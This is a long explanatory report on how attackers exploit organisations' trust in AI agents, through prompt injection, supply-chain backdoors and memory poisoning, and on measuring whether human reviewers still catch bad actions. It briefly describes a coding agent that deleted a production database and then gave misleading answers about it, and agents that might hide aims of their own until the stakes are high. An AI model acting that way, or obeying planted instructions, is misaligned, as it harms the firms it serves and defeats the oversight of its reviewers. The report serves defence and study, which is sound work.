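# Defending against attackers who exploit trust in usually reliable AI agents

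## AI agents, the trust they earn and the attackers who use it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending email, changing records or paying invoices. Most of today's agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with ordinary software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats the process. The software turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. It can also pause and show a person an approval prompt, which is a request to approve an action before it happens. An agent's independence depends largely on how often its software issues these prompts.

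An agent has no authority of its own. It works inside a user's login session, or through a machine account or access key that an administrator set up. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reports that an agent in a user's session may inherit far more access than its task needs, and that machine accounts often lack the session-by-session oversight that human logins get. Permissions can also combine to allow something nobody decided to allow. For example, an agent that is allowed to read confidential files and to write to customers can send a customer a confidential file.

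A defender needs a smaller unit than the whole agent. A pathway is one kind of action that an agent takes through one tool with one set of permissions, such as issuing refunds through the billing system or editing the public website's code. One agent may have dozens of pathways, some trivial and some that could ruin the firm.

Agents at a hypothetical company take 10,000 actions a week. They read records, web pages or inboxes 6,000 times, edit code 3,000 times, send 900 emails, and make 100 payments or changes to access permissions. No one could review all of these actions carefully, and after a few months without incident, people stop trying.

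### How checking stops

Sometimes a company deliberately stops checking an agent's work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding agents into six levels by what a person must still approve. At the lowest level, the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. At the middle levels, the agent runs commands itself, and the developer approves individual commands or only the risky ones. At the next level up, the developer sees only the finished outcome, and by then a flaw may already have reached shared systems. At the top level, people approve only policies and exceptions. The levels describe how an agent is used, so one product can be used at several levels, and moving it up may only require changing its settings.

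People also stop checking an agent's work without deciding to. Snyk's *Human-agent trust exploitation*, a security vendor's training page, gives an invented example in which an engineer named Maya approves security changes on an agent's advice. At first she compares its summaries with the raw logs. The agent keeps being right, so she checks less thoroughly, and her manager praises the faster turnaround. She has little incentive to keep checking, because each time the agent is right she loses twenty minutes that day, while any harm from not checking is remote and may never happen. The audit log records "approved by a senior engineer" whether or not she read the evidence.

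A high-trust pathway is one whose actions normally go ahead without anyone examining them, whatever the written policy requires. For example, if somebody clicks "yes" on each payment without reading it, payments are a high-trust pathway.

### Two ways for an outsider to act through an agent

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. It works because a language model takes in the user's request and the web page it is reading as the same thing, text; OWASP puts the weakness down to this lack of separation between data and instructions. Suppose the example company asks an agent to compare prices for office chairs, and one seller's page carries a line, in white type on a white background, asking any AI system that reads it to answer in rhyme. The price comparison comes back in couplets. Nobody has stolen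 a password or broken into anything. (Some writers, among them Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, also count manipulation typed straight into the system as "direct" injection. The planted, indirect kind matters more here, because the person it harms never sees it.)

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust. If an attacker slips a change into the latest version of a spell-checker that updates automatically, the publisher's customers receive it without doing anything unusual. For agents, OWASP includes models, code libraries, tools and the systems on which developers assemble software in the supply chain. These attacks can spread quickly. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, stayed on the public Python package index for three hours, and people downloaded it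 nearly 47,000 times, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

### Whose good record is it?

Attackers can get in through prompt injection or supply-chain attacks. Why nobody stops them once they are in is a separate question, and people often confuse three different situations when answering it.

Built trust is a good record that the attacker has earned personally, by behaving well before striking. A contributor to the xz compression library did this for years before planting a backdoor. At the example company, the attacker might make a free add-on for the coding agents and be useful and punctual for eighteen months before attacking. Every entry in this record is genuine, and checking the maker's identity doesn't help, because the maker is who everyone thinks they are.

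With taken-over trust, the attacker captures an account, software or agent whose record someone else earned. OWASP gives the example of a stolen agent identity, which lets a thief call the company's systems directly and bypass the agent's conversational interface and its safeguards. LiteLLM's users likewise relied on a reputation that the package had before the backdoor was added. Prompt injection is a brief takeover that may last for one task. Taken-over trust at least involves a moment when control changes hands, which a defender can hope to notice.

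An attacker can also succeed without a track record or anyone's trust if reviewers have stopped checking the agent's recommendations. Snyk points out that, without tampering with the agent, an adversary can send it a document or support ticket, which it will turn into a recommendation that looks like its usual ones. The agent works as designed, but a reviewer who no longer reads such recommendations approves this one without asking where the request came from.

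A single attack can involve more than one of these, and an attacker who plants an instruction usually benefits from both a captured agent and a lapsed check. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Tighter control of credentials helps against takeover but does little against a patient impostor. Limiting what an agent is allowed to do because of its good record helps against both. If nobody reads what they approve, however, the only remedy is a check that someone actually carries out.

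All three involve an outsider. An agent can also do damage through its own error, such as misreading a date or inventing an invoice number. In principle, it might also have bad aims of its own, pursuing something its owners do not want and hiding the fact. At one point OWASP separates these cases, describing misaligned behaviour as arising without direct malicious input and as distinct from random error. A few pages later, the same document's definition of misaligned behaviour includes agents that attackers have manipulated. A case that OWASP's contributors often cite is also hard to classify. In Sotiropoulos's account, an agent at the coding platform Replit hallucinated a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. The deletion looks like error, but the answers look like something worse, and the outward facts are not enough to tell which it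 was.

After an incident, an organisation's response depends on the cause. It corrects an agent that made a mistake, withdraws one with bad aims, and looks for an intruder only if there is one. When the organisation decides what to check, though, an agent with bad aims belongs in the same group as attackers, because it too could choose when to cause harm.

### Random error and chosen error

The example company's decision to stop checking was reasonable if the only risk was random error. Reid and colleagues accept that an organisation may tolerate a higher failure rate with fewer controls where the potential harm is minor, and OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions so that people can attend to high-risk anomalies.

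Suppose the agents make an error in one of every 1,000 actions, at random, and that checking one action costs $5 of someone's time.

| Kind of action | Actions a week | Expected errors | Typical cost of an error | Expected weekly loss | Cost of examining all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 6,000 | 6 | $20 | $120 | $30,000 |
| Code edits | 3,000 | 3 | $500 | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Outgoing emails | 900 | 0.9 | $1,000 | $900 | $4,500 |
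| Payments and permission changes | 100 | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $500 |

Examining the 100 payments and permission changes pays for itself. Examining the other 9,900 actions would cost $49,500 a week and prevent at most $2,520 of loss.

An attacker might also manage, about once in a hundred weeks, to make an agent take one harmful action. Random errors fall anywhere, but an attacker can choose the action that does the most damage without being reviewed. Since payments are reviewed, that might be a code edit that exposes the customer database, costing $1 million. This averages $10,000 a week, four times the loss from all the unreviewed random errors. Yet the agents' error rate would barely change, rising from 1,000 to 1,001 errors in a million actions.

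Under random error, the expected loss on a pathway is n × p × L, where n is the number of actions, p is the chance that any one is wrong, and L is the average loss from a wrong one. Under attack, it is closer to q × M, where q is the chance that the attacker gets an action through and M is the greatest damage that any unexamined action can do. This loss doesn't depend on the number of actions, so a rarely used pathway is no safer. The company can estimate p from experience because it is a property of the agent, but q depends on the company's own defences and on who is attacking. Removing a check therefore raises q even though p stays the same.

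This is also why a long clean record is less reassuring than it seems. Half a million good actions in a year give a very precise estimate of p, but almost no information about q if nobody attacked during that year. If an attacker built the trust deliberately, the good actions were part of the attack.

Outsiders can easily guess the broad pattern of which pathways go unexamined, because most firms watch money more closely than lookups. They know less about the specifics, and a defender can limit their knowledge further by being unpredictable. Lookups are also riskier than the table suggests. A wrong one costs $20, but lookups bring in outside text, and an instruction picked up during a lookup can cause harm in a code edit an hour later.

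An agent's own errors are also less random than the table assumes. Reid and colleagues point out that when a company runs many copies of one agent, a single flaw can cause the same error in all of them. An average of ten errors a week may mean none for months and then several hundred in an afternoon.

Examining everything is still not worth the cost. Reading all 3,000 code edits would cost $15,000 a week, more than the $10,000 that the attack costs on average. But if only 100 of those edits can touch the customer database, examining those 100 costs $500. The attacker must then settle for the most damaging action that still goes unexamined, and the defender's task is to limit the damage that action can do.

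### How OWASP names the problem

OWASP (2025) calls part of this problem "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". It is the ninth item (ASI09) on OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, which was compiled with more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work on the list, defines the risk as attackers exploiting users' over-trust in an agent's output "through deception, emotional manipulation, or fake explainability" to obtain unsafe or fraudulent approvals. Fake explainability here means giving convincing reasons that are not the real ones.

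He illustrates this with a supplier payment. An AI assistant tells a finance worker that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, but the verification relied on a false entry that an attacker had planted in the assistant's stored memory, and the worker pays. At the example company, this would be one of the 100 actions that somebody examines, but it would still go through because the examiner looks only at the agent's summary, not the invoice.

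It is unclear how often this happens. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) give named incidents for six of the ten items, but not for ASI09. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an approval obtained by deceit looks like any other approval in the logs. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how 303 people responded to compromised agents, security warnings often increased users' trust in the agent, presumably the opposite of what such warnings are meant to do. Over 90% of the participants whom the agents had deceived said afterwards that they had become more cautious, though self-reports are weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

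ASI09 is also limited to approvals that a person gives. When an agent acts without asking anyone, there is no one to deceive, so the same attack falls under other items on the list, such as goal hijacking (ASI01), abuse of identity and privilege (ASI03) or supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04). A company that prepared only for ASI09 would protect its 100 payments and permission changes but add no protection to the other 9,900 actions.

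## Measuring how much of an agent's work is still checked

The example company's written policy may require a person to approve every payment, but its protection against an attack depends on whether that person would stop a bad one. The company can only find that out by measuring. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom ask organisations to establish "ongoing visibility and assurance" over their agents. Few people seem to keep even the records needed for this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents did.

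### Building the inventory

The work starts with a list of pathways. The company should draw it up from the agents' access rights as well as from records of past activity, because the records leave out anything an agent can do but has not done yet, and an attacker may be the first to try it. It should also split any pathway whose actions differ greatly in the damage they could do. The example company would separate the 100 weekly code edits that can touch the customer database from the other 2,900, and payments from changes to access permissions. For each pathway it then records:

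1. the volume, meaning how many actions the agents take in a week;
2. the share that a person looks at before the action takes effect;
3. the time that person spends on each review;
4. the refusal rate, meaning the share of approval prompts that people turn down;
5. the standing permissions, which are settings that let actions go ahead without a prompt, such as a rule somebody created months ago by clicking "don't ask again";
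6. the catch rate, meaning the share of harmful actions reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops.

The company uses seeded tests to learn the catch rate because it can't wait for real attacks. A seeded test is a harmless imitation of a harmful action, placed among the agent's real actions.

Agent software can supply much of the rest. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can send activity records from across an organisation to one place. For each permission decision, the log records the tool's name, whether the request was accepted or rejected, and whether the decision came from a configuration setting, an automatic script or the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps a similar record, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026). Dividing the number of decisions people made by the total number of decisions gives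 a first estimate of the share of actions that a person saw. An action that went ahead because a user had earlier chosen "don't ask again" counts as unseen, however the log labels it.

According to Niemi's guide for the software company Elastic, Claude Code exports none of this data until someone turns on the export, and even then it leaves out users' requests and the details of each command unless an administrator chooses to include them. A company that turned on only the basic export could count its approvals without knowing what people had approved.

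Review time can show that someone didn't read a prompt, but not that they did. Someone who approves a forty-line script in two seconds has not read it, but someone who takes four minutes may have been doing something else. For comparison, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Those who ruled on all 18 of its actions spent 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per action, and they were reading short descriptions in plain language.

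Reading an approval prompt is not always enough, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative prompts to 31. Prompts usually show a command but not its effects, so a request to run a project's setup script looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

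Reviewers' own accounts of how careful they are can be collected more quickly than measurements, but are a poor substitute for them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had grown less careful over time. The researchers think the last figure is probably too low. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the developers they studied often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

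People who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily look carefully at what it asks to do along the way. In Wu's survey, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions often without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who hadn't). This gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents, which suggests that security training records don't show who is checking.

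### What changes as people gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's own products. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action automatically approved in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.

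In Anthropic's view, users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The other reading is that people become less vigilant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI systems erodes the mental skills needed to oversee them. The Decoder's news report on the February study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, was also more skeptical about the interruptions, saying that experienced users grant agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

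The figures fit both readings. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people switching to the setting they had always wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions regardless of how closely they supervise. The study covered people who had signed up since September 2025, so those who had reached 750 sessions were very heavy users and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

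For a defender, the reasons users interrupt an agent matter more than how often they do it. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu's developers gave similar answers: 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A person can closely check whether the agent is building the right thing without ever looking for signs of an intruder. Interrupting also takes time, and the median turn, at about 45 seconds, is long enough for an agent to send a file to a stranger. The rise in interruptions is therefore decent evidence that experienced users still follow their agents' work, but weak evidence that they would stop an attack.

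The same study found less human involvement in complex tasks, where it was harder to provide. Among Anthropic's business customers and other outside developers, a person had some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Why an approval rate proves little

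Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported starker figures. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and many see few prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules for general-purpose tools such as Python, which in practice allow nearly as much. About 62% had at some point used bypass mode, which turns the prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, so an inventory of standing permissions goes out of date quickly.

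People may have stopped checking, but the 97% approval rate cannot show whether they have. Suppose that 3 prompts in every 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those three and approves the other 997, for an approval rate of 99.7%. Another reviewer refuses 30 prompts in every 1,000 at random, without reading any, for an approval rate of 97%. The second reviewer refuses ten times as many prompts but stops only one dangerous action in about 11,000 prompts.

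In general, if d is the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer refuses anyway, then

approval rate = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f].

With d at 0.003, going from a reviewer who catches nothing to one who catches everything lowers the approval rate by 0.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the variation comes from f, and people refuse harmless actions for many reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, against 3% of individual permission requests. That suggests people do read plans, but it is little reason to think that two in five plans are dangerous. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, put the approval rate at 93%. The rate has risen since then, which could mean that people are paying less attention, or that the agent now asks for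 fewer things they don't want.

The inventory should still include the refusal rate because it helps the company decide where to look first. If one reviewer refuses 4% of prompts and a colleague who gets the same kind of prompts has refused none of the last 5,000, the company should test the colleague.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Measuring the catch rate itself requires showing reviewers actions already known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study, away from their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command could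 do no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that evaluates actions before they run. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate stayed flat regardless of how long the session had lasted.

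The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and that 110 got past both. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the check alone. If people's catches had been unrelated to the check's, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, not 6. Presumably people mostly caught the obvious commands, which the check also caught.

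The testers in the study had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the study can estimate an average across people (the 95% interval is 11.6% to 15.8%) but not how much individuals differ. For the same reason, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would choose one that looked ordinary, and both the people and the check would probably do worse on that.

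Anthropic also makes the product that performed better, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted in a commentary also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it let through 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a production-level harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But this comparison was observational, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways, and a model did the grading.

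The 13.6% rate in Anthropic's study does not hold in every setting. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action by hand blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond what the user had asked for, more than four times as many. Their job was easier because bad actions were common (7 of 18) and each prompt described the action in everyday words. Even so, the results varied widely by action. About 88% of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A company that tests its reviewers with only one kind of action could therefore badly misjudge how many bad actions they stop.

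### How many seeded tests are enough

The example company therefore needs its own tests for each pathway that it relies on a reviewer to protect. Each test should resemble the harm that the pathway makes possible and reach the reviewer in the usual way, but approving it should have no effect. For payments, the test might be an invoice from an invented supplier whose bank account belongs to the company.

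Suppose that reviewers catch 24 of 30 such invoices. The observed catch rate is 80%, but a run of luck in either direction could have produced it. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Anthropic also used for its interruption rates. For an observed rate p from n tests, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

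With p = 0.8 and n = 30, this gives 62.7% to 90.5%, so the reviewers may be letting through fewer than one harmful payment in ten or more than one in three. Catching 80 of 100 would narrow the range to 71–87%, and catching 240 of 300 would narrow it to 75–84%. Even a perfect score on 30 tests is compatible with a true catch rate of 89%.

Professional evaluations have the same problem. Anthropic's earlier post reported that the automated check missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user authorised, but there were only 52 such cases. If 17% means 9 misses, the confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

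The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the invented invoices were easier to spot than a real fraud. It also assumes that the tests are independent, and 30 tests answered by one person are weak evidence about that person's colleagues. Pooling results across pathways narrows the interval but hides the differences that the company is looking for.

### Reading a finished inventory

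After a few months, the example company's inventory might look like this:

| Pathway | Actions a week | Seen by a person | Median review time | Refused | Standing permissions | Seeded tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 6,000 | 0% | – | – | All lookups | Not tested |
| Code edits that can touch the customer database | 100 | 100% | 45 seconds | 4% | None | 14 of 20 |
| Other code edits | 2,900 | 30% | 3 seconds | 2% | Eight developers' "don't ask again" rules | 3 of 20 |
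| Outgoing emails | 900 | 10% | 6 seconds | 5% | Replies to existing customers | 5 of 10 |
| Payments | 80 | 100% | 70 seconds | 1% | None | 24 of 30 |
| Permission changes | 20 | 100% | 4 seconds | 0% | None | 1 of 10 |

Going by refusals, email reviewers look the strictest and payment reviewers among the most lax. The seeded tests suggest the opposite, although ten tests are too few to be confident about email.

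For an agent's random mistakes, the chance that a person stops a harmful action is the share of actions people see multiplied by the share of harmful ones they catch when they look. For ordinary code edits, that is 30% × 15%, or 4.5%. An attacker who can steer the agent into an edit covered by a "don't ask again" rule avoids review, so the company should assume a zero chance that a reviewer will stop an attack.

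Permission changes are the worst surprise. Every one has a named approver, but the reviewers caught only one of ten tests, and even the top of the 95% interval is only 40%. In practice this is a high-trust pathway, even though it isn't labelled as one, and it is dangerous because a single bad change can give an agent access to the other pathways. It is also easy to fix, since spending five minutes on each of the 20 changes a week would take somebody an hour and forty minutes.

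## Deciding how much a good record should unlock

The example company came to approve permission changes with little review, though nobody had decided that it should. The agents' requests had been sound for months, and each one made the next seem less worth reading. Researchers who study employees who harm their employers described this process long before AI agents were common and named it the trust trap.

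### The trust trap

The idea came from a February 2004 workshop at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT programme had been studying insider attacks with the US Secret Service. Andersen, Cappelli and colleagues (2004) seem to have been the first to publish it, in *Preliminary System Dynamics Maps of the Insider Cyber-threat Problem*.

The trap begins when a manager who trusts an employee sees less reason to pay for monitoring. The organisation then detects fewer precursors, the small violations and trial runs that often come before an attack. This makes the risk look smaller, so the manager trusts the employee more and cuts monitoring again. This can happen whether or not the employee is honest, because an organisation that has stopped monitoring gets the same clean reports about everyone.

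Two other loops feed this one. In the "detection trap", an organisation that detects little has no evidence that it should spend more on detection. In the other, an employee who gets away with small violations comes to see larger ones as safe. The workshop's full diagram contained over 4,000 loops, and the team that picked out these three described them as hypotheses that still needed testing.

In one of the six publicly documented cases the workshop drew on, a bank's currency trader recorded fictitious deals that made his trading look profitable. The bank gave him bonuses, a promotion and more independence, and its back office accepted data from his own computer instead of the official terminal. This lasted four years and involved about $500 million in trading losses, until the sums he needed to cover his transactions made officials suspicious. He had earned his independence with records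 he wrote himself, and an agent whose reviewers judge it only by its own summaries is in much the same position.

In another of the cases, Tim Lloyd had worked for Omega for 11 years when the company's growth reduced him from technical authority to ordinary team member. He became disruptive, moved the company's programs onto a single server, and told colleagues to stop keeping copies. Managers reprimanded him twice but treated his conduct as a personnel matter, and Andersen and colleagues found no evidence of a security audit. Three weeks after Omega fired him, code he had left behind deleted more than 1,000 programs, at a cost of about $10 million.

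These cases illustrate the trap but can't test it. The researchers chose them partly because each involved a trusted insider and a weak response to warnings, and did not compare them with firms that trusted their staff as much and came to no harm.

A later CERT study, *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008), examined 30 cases of sabotage. In 87% of them the organisation missed technical warning signs, such as secret accounts, as we would expect from the trust trap. But in 97% of them supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand. Those organisations had some of the information they needed and did not act on it, so better detection alone might not have prevented the sabotage. Moore and colleagues caution that their findings cannot be generalised with confidence to other cases.

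### Trusted people and large losses

Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) was written for managers of nuclear sites, but many of its cases come from elsewhere, including the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. After a military operation against Sikh separatists and a series of death threats, officials strengthened security around her home, mainly against attack from outside. Some also suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people from one community. Two of her guards, a long-serving favourite and a recent recruit, then killed her. Whatever the merits of the proposal she rejected, length of service had not distinguished the safe guards from the dangerous ones.

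The other case involves people whose loyalty may never have changed. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. In Bunn and Sagan's account, the thieves kidnapped the managers' families and forced both managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him. The two-person rule protected the bank against one corrupt manager, but not against someone who got control of both at once.

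Bunn and Sagan picked these cases because they went wrong, so they cannot tell a defender how often trusted people do serious harm. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has much larger numbers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for, and losses rise with length of service:

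| Time with the organisation | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10% | $50,000 | $10,000 to $240,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 | $20,000 to $494,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 | $30,000 to $984,000 |
| Over 10 years | 21% | $200,000 | $32,000 to $1,100,000 |

These figures are only correlations, so they don't show that trust caused the larger losses. People who stay for ten years also tend to be older and more senior, and losses differ much more by seniority than by tenure. The median loss was $50,000 for ordinary employees, $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives. Someone in their first year has also had less time to steal.

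ACFE asked each investigator for the largest fraud they had examined between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations that had identified a culprit with reasonable certainty. Small frauds are therefore under-represented, and undetected ones are missing. The shares in the table also don't show which employees are most likely to steal, because the survey didn't count honest employees. If most of the workforce has been there for less than five years, most of the thieves probably will have been too.

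ACFE also found that 88% of the fraudsters had never been charged with or convicted of fraud, and that 85% had no known history of being disciplined for it at work. Most honest employees presumably have clean records too, so a clean record does little to distinguish them from fraudsters. The figures fit the view that losses depend on what a person can access, but they don't prove it.

### Why an enemy tells the truth about small things

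Economists have modelled more exactly what a good record is worth. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a receiver makes a series of decisions, some more important than others, and relies each time on a report from a sender who knows the facts. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver doesn't know which, but finds out after each decision whether the report was true.

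Suppose the receiver starts with a belief p that the sender is a friend. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy tells it with probability t. After one true report, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new p = p / [p + (1 − p) × t].

If p is 90% and an enemy would lie half the time, one true report raises the belief to 94.7%, and five in a row raise it to 99.7%. If an enemy would always tell the truth about small matters, t is 1 and the belief stays at 90%, even after 10,000 true reports. The record still shows that the sender is competent, but it gives the receiver no evidence about whose side the sender is on.

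An enemy has good reason to tell the truth while the decisions are small and larger ones lie ahead. The receiver stops listening after one lie, so an enemy who waits gives up little and keeps the chance of a bigger gain later. Once a decision matters more than everything that might follow, the enemy gains more by lying, which Sobel's abstract calls cashing in on a reputation.

So the receiver's original doubt returns when a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose the example company is 90% sure of the maker of a free add-on, and the add-on requests access that could cause a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, and eighteen months of useful small jobs may not reduce it. The company should not grant high-stakes access on the basis of a record earned on small jobs.

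Sobel's theory also explains how people can work together for years without binding contracts. Many organisations rely on something similar when they promote staff step by step. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied a related game in which the person with hidden motives makes the decisions and an adviser supplies the facts. The players can also choose how much is at stake in each round. If the conflict of interest may be large, both sides do best by starting with small stakes and raising them, because the prospect of larger stakes gives a biased decision-maker a reason to behave well now.

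The stakes may have to grow steeply. With two rounds and the payoffs in their model, a biased decision-maker has reason to behave well in the first round only if the second stake is at least 4b² times the first, where b measures how far the decision-maker's hidden aim is from the adviser's. The second stake must be at least four times the first if b is 1, and sixteen times if b is 2.

Gradual promotion therefore encourages good behaviour in the earlier rounds, but it does not remove the biased person, who has no reason to hold back in the last one. Atakan and colleagues find that in their game neither side would gain from exposing the bias at the start, because the exchange of information is valuable while it lasts. Leaving the bias hidden may suit a manufacturer advising a retailer on prices, but it is a poor fit for a company whose last round gives access to its customer database.

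These models assume that attackers are patient. The evidence on software suppliers bears on how often that is true, but defenders don't need to know this before limiting what an account can do, because the limits also reduce the loss when a thief steals an account and misuses it the same day.

### Who pays for the checking

Organisations neglect worthwhile limits and checks partly because of the detection trap. Another reason is that the people who could prevent a loss often don't bear it, as Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001).

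His best-known example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively because they bore the losses.

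The same split can occur inside one company. At the example company, attacks cause an average loss of $10,000 a week, and reviewing the 100 weekly code edits that can touch the customer database costs $500. If reviewers stopped real attacks as often as they caught seeded tests on this pathway (14 of 20), the reviews would prevent $7,000 of those losses each week, fourteen times what they cost.

But suppose that only 2% of such a loss would come out of the development team's budget, and the legal department, the insurer and the customers would bear the rest. The reviews then save the team $140 a week but cost it $500. A sensible team leader will ask to drop them, and will have a year of clean results to support the request. The company can deal with this by paying for reviews from a central budget, or by charging more of any loss to the team. In either case, the team that gains from faster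 work should not decide how much its agents may do unreviewed.

### How far agents resemble employees

All the evidence so far concerns people, and AI agents differ from people in several relevant ways. Most of these differences are reasons to give an agent's record less weight than an employee's.

Employees who commit fraud can lose their jobs and their liberty. In ACFE's cases, organisations fired 68% of the culprits and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of the referrals ended in a conviction. An agent has no career, salary or liberty at stake, and if it is shut down, the outsider who hijacked it loses only one way in. Audits can still deter people who could be penalised, such as a supplier with a contract to protect, so their deterrent effect depends on who is behind the agent. An agent with bad aims of its own might have something to lose if discovery would end its access,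 but then it would have the same reason to wait as Sobel's enemy.

Employees are also separate individuals. Suppose one approver in a hundred would let a particular fraudulent request through. If a company requires approval from two people who judge independently, both will approve it about one time in 10,000. If the two approvers are copies of one model with the same instructions, whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other, and the rate may stay close to one in a hundred. People's failures can also coincide, as they did in the Northern Bank robbery, but those thieves had to take control of two households, while a single planted document may mislead every copy of an agent that reads it.

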